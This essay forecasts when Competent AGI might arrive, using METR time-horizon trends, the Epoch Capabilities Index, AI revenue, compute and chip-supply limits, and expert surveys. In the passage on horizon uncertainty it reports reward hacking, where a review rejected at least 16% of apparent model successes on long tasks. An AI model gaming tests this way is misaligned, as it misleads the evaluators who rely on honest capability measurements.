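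Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. The horizons of the best models of 2023 and 2024 were growing through much of that 2-to-30-minute range, so a doubling time that includes those years may make progress look faster than it was.

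Measuring growth from March 2025 avoids this problem because the task length was about an hour then. It rose from about 1 hour to 27 in 20 months, which is 4.75 doublings, or about 4.2 months per doubling. This estimate is rough because METR changed the tasks in between, but it agrees fairly well with the official ones.

The horizons are much less certain than the rate. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable, and METR (2026) acknowledged in February that the best models had nearly exhausted the set. Reward hacking also introduces error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a review that rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours. The new tasks of November 2026 relieve the shortage of hard tasks, but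 METR states in the title of its report on them that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

An independent reanalysis suggests that these errors have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which could change the doubling time too.

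### Extending the trend

If the trend continues, the time until AI can complete tasks of a given length is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the present horizon. From the present horizon of 27 hours, a work-month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away.

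The table repeats the calculation for 80% success. Metavert puts the 80% horizon at three to four hours for models whose 50% horizon is 16 hours or more, and the table starts from three hours. All dates count from November 2026.

| Target | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| Work-year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
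| Work-month, 80% success | 5.8 | 21 months (August 2028) | 41 months (April 2030) |
| Work-year, 80% success | 9.4 | 34 months (September 2029) | 66 months (May 2032) |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays each target by about 11 months at the fast rate and 22 months at the old one. Three hours may be too low a starting point for the newest models. Starting from a fifth of 27 hours, or 5.4 hours, would bring the 80% dates forward by three months at the fast rate and six at the old one.

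METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. If the fitted curve held at that success rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. The 99% horizon would then have to double about ten times to reach a work-month, which would take until the end of 2029 at the fast rate and late 2032 at the old rate.

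People also fall short of 99% reliability on these tasks. In HCAST, the largest of the original task sets, Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 timed human attempts, or 51%. Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult, so requiring 99% reliability is stricter than the level's definition, at least for long and difficult tasks. This doesn't apply to work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as bookkeeping, because people make few errors in it.

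The projected date for AI completing month-long tasks has moved closer since METR's first extrapolation. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from today's 27 hours, even growth at the old rate would reach it before late 2028. But faster growth is not certain to last. In January 2026 Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

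Every date in the table falls within six years. If a work-year horizon on METR's tasks amounted to Competent AGI, the trend would put its arrival well within the five-to-ten-year forecast. The trend is weaker evidence on whether the later levels will take longer. A shrinking doubling time is evidence against a general slowdown, but nobody knows how many doublings separate the median skilled adult from the 90th percentile.

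### From software tasks to most cognitive tasks

Level 2 is defined by a percentile, while a time horizon measures task length, so no particular horizon corresponds to Level 2. Models may already meet the standard in METR's own field, since Kinniment and colleagues found that they usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. It is doubtful whether this result extends to most cognitive tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, an inference that METR rejects. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions, and the people it times are new to each project.

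The effect on the forecast depends on whether AI is only behind on other work or also improving more slowly at it. If its horizon on some kind of work is ten times shorter than on METR's tasks but doubles just as often, the forecast dates are 3.3 doublings later, which is about one year at the fast rate or two years at the old rate. If the horizon on that work doubles half as often, the gap keeps growing, and the software trend can't be used to forecast a date for that work.

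The advantage people gain from knowing a project looks like a fixed gap. METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The AI's performance was consistent with the contractors' times. Measured against someone who knows the code, a 27-hour horizon shrinks to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. This matters for Competent AGI in many jobs, because the median accountant or engineer has usually been with the same employer for a while. At the fast rate, it delays the forecast by 8 to 15 months.

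A more general worry is that real work is messier than METR's test tasks. To examine this, Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder than a test, such as limited resources, novelty and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. However, success rates on the two groups rose at similar speeds, with no sign that progress on the messier group was levelling off. This is METR's best reply to its critics, but it covers only a limited range of messiness, since a program could score even the messiest of these tasks.

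Tasks that can be scored automatically are also easier to train on. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, and the method works best when a computer can recognise success at once. Success at choosing a promising research direction can't be recognised so quickly. METR's November report therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

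Models are still improving at such work. A year earlier, METR rated the best attempts at test design "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, and two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

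OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines work that the company's employees hand to AI. Without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The 50% horizon for that work is therefore around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Success varied widely with the type of work. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

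*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the trend by comparing internal figures from OpenAI and Google with a curve that estimates newer models' METR horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the curve gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

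Much of that gap comes from the curve. METR's measured figure two months later was also about 27 hours, but for 50% success, and the matching 80% horizon is probably three to five hours. OpenAI's 12 minutes is 15 to 25 times shorter than that. Impossible tasks could explain some of the remaining difference. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over can't be done as described, no model can reach 80% success on them at any length. METR, by contrast, confirmed that a person could complete each of its original tasks.

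Naam's point about speed is stronger. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. This conflicts with METR's finding that AI improves at the same rate on messier work. Four months of data from one company are too little to overturn a trend of several years, but a year of such data would be better evidence about Competent AGI than another doubling on METR's tasks.

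Differences in horizon length are even larger outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found exponential growth in other kinds of task, including self-driving and visual computer use, though often with poorer data. In January, METR (2026) summarised the results, reporting that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw poorly. If the hundredfold gap still held, AI would reach a work-month in visual computer use around September 2029 at the fast rate, or April 2032 at the old rate. Newer models operate computers much better, so the gap has probably narrowed. METR also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, but physical work doesn't count towards the DeepMind levels.

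The method doesn't work for some kinds of work because length is a poor guide to difficulty. For example, success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects didn't fall as projects got longer, so there is no length at which it drops below 50%, and therefore no time horizon to extrapolate.

The horizon can also grow while an ability fails to improve. On the enlarged task set, the horizon rose about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet both models scored zero for long-term memory storage on the AGI Score. METR's tasks are self-contained and don't require a model to remember last month's work, so a model can improve at them for years without that ability. The fixed gaps would move the dates back by a few years at most, so a forecast of five to ten years could still hold. A missing ability could delay Competent AGI for much longer if "most" tasks means nine in ten.

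### The Epoch Capabilities Index and AI revenue

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. This lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

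Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. GPT-6 Astra then set a record of 169, and Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 in November. That five-point gain took about two months, but would have taken about four at the earlier rate. One jump between two models is weak evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found faster progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

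The ECI is only partly independent of METR's trend, since both draw heavily on work with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models take without external tools, but had too little data to rule one out. Growth in the ECI may slow because of this reliance on programming and mathematics. As models reach the top scores on benchmarks in those subjects, further gains will have to come from harder tests or from subjects in which training works less well. No score on the ECI marks the Competent level, either. The two models that ranked highest in November were the ones Hong found below Epoch's standard for an employee.

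Revenue has the advantage of reflecting what customers value rather than what test designers choose to measure. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That sum would reach $10 trillion in about 4.2 years (late 2030) if it tripled every year, or in 6.6 years (early 2033) if it doubled. Ten trillion dollars is a little under a tenth of the world's present yearly output, and customers would be unlikely to pay that much for systems that did only a few kinds of work well.

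Tripling can't go on for long after that, because two more years would bring revenue to $90 trillion, most of today's world economy. It may end much sooner. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months at about $50 billion, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Revenue also has to grow fast enough to pay for the increasing computing power behind new models. And revenue can overstate or understate capability. Price competition can hold it down while the systems improve, and companies often take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so Competent AGI could exist in a laboratory long before it earned close to $10 trillion.

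## Compute, algorithms and money: how long the growth can last

The time-horizon trend doesn't explain why AI has improved, so on its own it is a weak reason to expect further improvement. A stronger argument is that AI systems become more capable when developers train them with more computing power, or compute, and with better methods. Compute has grown and methods have improved very fast for years. If that continues long enough, Competent AGI could well arrive within five to ten years. But this growth depends on chip factories, electricity, money and researchers, and limits on these will probably start to slow it between 2028 and 2032.

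### From compute to capability

Researchers use the term "scaling laws" for the regular relationships between the compute that goes into training a model and how well the model performs. The original laws, from around 2020, describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as compute grows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the idea to METR's time horizon. Their relationship is

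*Y* = *k* (*A* × *C*)^γ

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the training compute, and *k* and γ are constants. *A* is the gain from better algorithms. If a new method lets a developer match an old model with a third of the compute, *A* triples. The product *A* × *C* is the effective compute.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, a common estimate, then γ is about 0.48, because 12^0.48 ≈ 3.3. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would then make the horizon about nine times longer.

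Whitfill and colleagues tested the formula on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. One slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This is only moderate support for the formula, because the researchers estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

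### How fast effective compute grows

The twelvefold estimate appears in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. Epoch AI's figures are higher.

| | 80,000 Hours | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growth per year | 4x | 5x (90% interval 4x to 6x) |
| Gain from algorithms and data, per year | 3x | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x), one researcher's best guess |
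| Effective compute, growth per year | 12x | 50x |

The compute figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that each dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year. This is an average since 2020, though, and recent growth may have been slower. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

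The gain from algorithms is much less certain. Anson Ho, who made the tenfold guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found that published estimates, including their error bars, ranged from 1.1x to 300x a year. The familiar estimate of 3x comes from his own 2024 study, which covered only the first stage of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3x, based on the falling price of running open models.

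Much of the gain may also depend on compute continuing to grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as models get larger. These were the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Ho takes the result seriously but notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gain, and the benefit of better data may depend less on scale.

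### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Until 2024, developers spent most training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In autumn 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to a correct answer. GPT-4 had barely beaten random guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, while o1 scored 70%, about as well as people with PhDs in the subject. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

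Models also began to think for longer before answering. 80,000 Hours reports that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept improving as OpenAI increased its thinking time up to a hundredfold. OpenAI's models later produced more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Thinking on that scale is too expensive for everyday use, but a laboratory could use it to reach one of the DeepMind levels before customers could afford to do the same.

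The higher estimates fit the recent acceleration. If effective compute now grows fiftyfold a year and γ is still 0.48, the horizon should double about every 4.4 months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months.

Some of that acceleration was a one-off. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on it for its R1 model. Developers could therefore increase the compute used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the total.

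### The biological anchors estimate

The formula doesn't give the amount of effective compute a system needs to reach the Competent level. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to derive such a figure from biology. Her biological anchors method estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Her median date was around 2050.

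That date is now outdated. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that it was more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in software. She had deliberately lowered her figure for software, partly because benchmarks can exaggerate practical gains. In 2023, in the discussion *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, or about 2036. By February 2026, Ho believed Cotra's estimate was somewhere in the 2030s. 80,000 Hours thinks leading models may now be passing the brain's training compute. If so, that much compute isn't enough to reach Level 2 in the stricter sense, at least with present methods.

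### Chips and the machines that make them

The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, used most of its best capacity for phones and could switch it to AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI now takes about half of that capacity, so one more doubling would use all of it. Other inputs are already scarce. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025.

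Further growth has to come from new factories, which take two to three years to build. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, as 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. The company is investing $60–64 billion this year and still expects supply to be tighter in 2027.

The factories in turn need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, worked out the limit this sets on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026. A gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips requires about 2 million EUV exposures. One machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 exposures a year, so each gigawatt of chips a year needs about three and a half machines. ASML was making about 70 machines a year,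 and Patel expected it to make a little over 100 a year by 2030, when the world would have about 700 in total. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

By then, adding 100 machines a year to an existing 600 would raise capacity by only 17%. 80,000 Hours, drawing on Patel's remarks, assumes 20% a year from 2029. This may be too low. Patel left out improvements in the machines' speed, and ASML is now looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028, according to analysts cited in Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML still expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

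### Electricity, money and researchers

Electricity is probably a looser limit. By 80,000 Hours' figures, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. But chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Tripling compute every year would therefore roughly double the power needed each year, while growth of 1.56x a year would raise it by only about 11%. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Building power plants still takes time, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers could slow it further.

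Companies can afford the next few years of growth. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has projected that a model of the size possible around 2028 would cost about $10 billion to train. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a single training run in 2032 would cost $1.5 trillion. That is more than 1% of the world's current annual output, and companies could pay for it only if AI brought in enormous revenue.

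Developers have also increased compute by making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to end around 2027, when runs will last about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer does better to wait for newer chips and methods.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. Another eight years at that rate would bring it to 300,000. 80,000 Hours thinks the research workforce can keep growing quickly until the end of the decade, but that its growth will slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace human researchers by then.

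### How much a slowdown would delay progress

Suppose that chip output grows 20% a year and work per chip grows 30% a year. Available compute then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. It has recently been tripling each year, which makes a ninefold increase in two years. At the slower rate, the same increase would take ln 9 / ln 1.56 = 4.9 years. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of chips sold has recently grown 2.5x a year. Two years of growth at that pace would take 4.1 years at the slower rate.

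The effect of slower compute growth on capability depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The table below starts from twelvefold growth in effective compute.

| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time for two years' progress at today's rate |
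|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rate | 4x a year | 3x a year | 12x a year | 2 years |
| Only compute slows | 1.56x | 3x | 4.7x | 3.2 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 1.56x | 1.4x | 2.2x | 6.2 years |

A slowdown would make the next few years the most likely time for Competent AGI to arrive. Nobody knows how much effective compute it needs, but suppose each further tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points to the probability that it has arrived. Twelvefold annual growth would then add about 11 points a year, and 2.2-fold growth about 3.5. If growth fell from the first rate to the second in 2030, the three years from 2027 to 2029 would add 32 points and the next seven years 24.

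The yearly chance of arrival implied by 80,000 Hours' own rough odds also declines, but less steeply. 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, 30% that it comes later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the first period ends in 2029, the chance of arrival in any year, given that it hasn't happened yet, falls from about 16% to about 11%. 80,000 Hours says these odds could easily move by 25 points. On either set of numbers, someone who forecasts Competent AGI within five to ten years shouldn't simply repeat that forecast in 2032 if it hasn't arrived by then.

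The slowdown would also lengthen the wait for any level that AI hadn't reached by then. Suppose each step up the DeepMind scale takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute. A step would take 1.9 years if effective compute grew twelvefold a year, and 5.8 years if it grew 2.2-fold a year. If Competent AGI arrived just before the slowdown, the step to Expert AGI would therefore take much longer than the one before it, even if it was no harder and ethical concerns didn't delay it. But two steps after the slowdown would take equally long, so the slowdown only partly supports the claim that every wait will be longer than the last.

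Whitfill and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending. In their projection, AI's 50% horizon reaches a month in 2033 instead of 2029, and its 80% horizon gets there seven years later than it otherwise would. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon because more of the progress towards it has to come after the slowdown. Horizons have since grown faster than the trend the researchers started from, so the projected dates are probably too late.

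### Erdil's case for several decades

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, thinks even the present growth in AI's inputs points to a longer wait. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that this happens within ten. Erdil estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from such work. Nvidia's revenue would reach that sum in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. He expected the growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

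Revenue growth at leading AI companies has sped up so far. 80,000 Hours puts it at 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annual rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. That is evidence against an early slowdown, though OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn is a reason for caution. Erdil has also shortened his forecast since the 2023 discussion, when his median for a very similar milestone was 40 years.

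He also argued that AI will need about as much computing power as human brains to do the same work. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in existence at the end of 2024 had the computing power of only about 4 million brains. If this computing power grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2028 and 1.56-fold a year afterwards, it would match that of the whole human population around 2038.

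Erdil's argument concerns how soon AI could replace workers everywhere. Competent AGI (Level 2) requires only one system, and its standard is much lower than automating all remote work. His 20-year median is therefore compatible with Level 2 arriving earlier. His doubts about revenue still matter, because revenue has to pay for the next round of chips.

### Missing data and slow learning

Another objection is that compute can't make up for missing training data. Running a year-long project or deciding what product to build gives reinforcement learning few answers that can be checked quickly, and people have written little about how they do such work. AI might then become superhuman at mathematics and coding but remain an assistant in most jobs. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, but the other work does not speed up, the engineer's output rises only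 about 1.8-fold.

80,000 Hours replies that reasoning skills carry over to other subjects to some extent, since o1 improved at legal reasoning apparently without having trained on it. It adds that AI can grade work that has no single right answer, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. The point about grading is weaker for plans whose results take years to appear, because a grader without those results can reward a plan that only looks good. Some of the data needed may exist only after companies have used AI in real jobs for years, and faster chips would do little to shorten that wait.

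Current systems also learn inefficiently. A person can master a complicated job with a few decades of experience, while a model trains on far more text than anyone could read. After training, the model usually doesn't update itself from its work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that this could be a major bottleneck. 80,000 Hours responds that more pretraining and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) might be enough. It adds that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two.

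The record since 2024 supports that optimism, but if continual learning requires a breakthrough, the growth of effective compute is a poor guide to when Competent AGI will arrive in the stricter sense of "most" tasks. 80,000 Hours thinks most of these obstacles can eventually be overcome, but accepts that they could delay AGI until the late 2030s, beyond the ten-year forecast.

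## What surveys, forecasting panels and AI developers expect

Formulas based on compute can't be used to estimate how long developers will take to build AI that keeps learning on the job, or whether they need to. Several organisations have collected guesses from people who know the field, and the central dates run from 2028 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Most describe a system well above Level 2, and some add conditions about cost or physical work that the DeepMind scale leaves out.

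### AI researchers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. In a nearly identical survey fourteen months earlier, the corresponding date was 2060. AI Impacts noted in its summary that individual researchers disagreed widely, so 2047 is not a consensus forecast.

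Machines that met this description would be well past Level 2. They would have to do every task, including physical ones, while Competent AGI needs to do only most cognitive tasks. They would also have to be cheaper than people, and the DeepMind scale ignores cost. How far past Level 2 they would be depends on what "human workers" means. If it means typical workers, the machines need to be only somewhat better than the median at every task. If it means the best workers, the machines would be an artificial superintelligence. Either way, Competent AGI should come before 2047, but the survey doesn't show how much earlier.

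AI Impacts asked another 774 researchers from the same sample about jobs instead of tasks. It defined an occupation as fully automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the survey, reports a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116, about 70 years later than the 50% date for tasks.

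The two dates are hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. But AI Impacts had told them to ignore any part of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

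The questions asked beforehand are a more likely cause. The jobs group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They probably still had that occupation in mind when they gave their final date, whereas "every task" doesn't bring a particular task to mind. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that, if both dates were right, AI would be better than people at everything, including AI research, for two generations while some jobs remained beyond it. He adds that the researchers who ran the survey were puzzled too.

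The gap predates ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, put full automation of labour 122 years away, again much later than machines that could do every task. The forecast date for full automation also moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A forecast that shifts by 48 years in fourteen months can't have much evidence behind it.

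Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the two groups' answers and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The tasks question alone had given 50% by 2047. His results also depended on how he fitted a curve to each person's few answers and how he then merged the curves. Quoting 2047 as the researchers' view therefore relies on one question wording and one statistical method.

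An older survey asked a question much closer to Level 2. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked researchers in 2019 when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The comparison group is almost the same as DeepMind's, and the 90% threshold puts a number on DeepMind's "most". The tasks come from a database of American occupations, so they include physical work. The answers predate ChatGPT and are too old to use, but asking researchers the same question today would test the five-to-ten-year forecast far better than asking about every task.

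AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and released the results in September 2026. The median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in the month the results came out. AI is furthest ahead in mathematics, so the researchers' forecasts for other subjects may be less wrong, but this error is a reason to treat their other late dates with caution.

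In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is the survey's best-known result, but it gives no date for AGI. The Decoder reports that the survey had 475 participants, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. The survey accompanied the work of a 24-member panel, which pointed to the same weaknesses that tests have found, including poor long-term planning and no ability to learn continuously.

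A researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI within ten years, if the missing ideas arrive in time, so the 76% that critics of short timelines often cite does not by itself show that respondents expect a long wait. The disagreement with the AI companies is also partly about definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, takes as its working assumption that the "current paradigm" will continue, but it counts new algorithms as part of that paradigm, along with more compute and data. A respondent who thinks AGI needs better algorithms as well as scale could therefore be in the 76% and agree with DeepMind.

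### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing group of forecasters about AI every month. The panel's 339 original experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events.

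For its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

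The 90th percentile is the threshold for Expert AGI, so 2050 is a forecast for Level 3, not Level 2. The Institute's definition is harder to meet than Level 3 because it applies to every occupation, sets "most" at nine tasks in ten, and requires a product sold at a limited price, which the DeepMind scale does not. It is easier in one respect, because the Institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance, so the bar doesn't rise as professionals get better AI tools. A footnote to the Institute's report gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. If the panellists had that version in mind, their dates are forecasts for something near Level 5.

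The 2050 date also assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates, reaching 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because each input is a median across many people.

The experts were predicting when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument, should answer 2045. Questions of this type are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement of the panel, reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that this misreported the answers, because the question had been about what panellists would say, and the Institute corrected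 its report.

On average, experts on the panel gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans. That is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which suggests that many of them see the Institute's definition of AGI as very demanding and think AI could transform society before meeting it.

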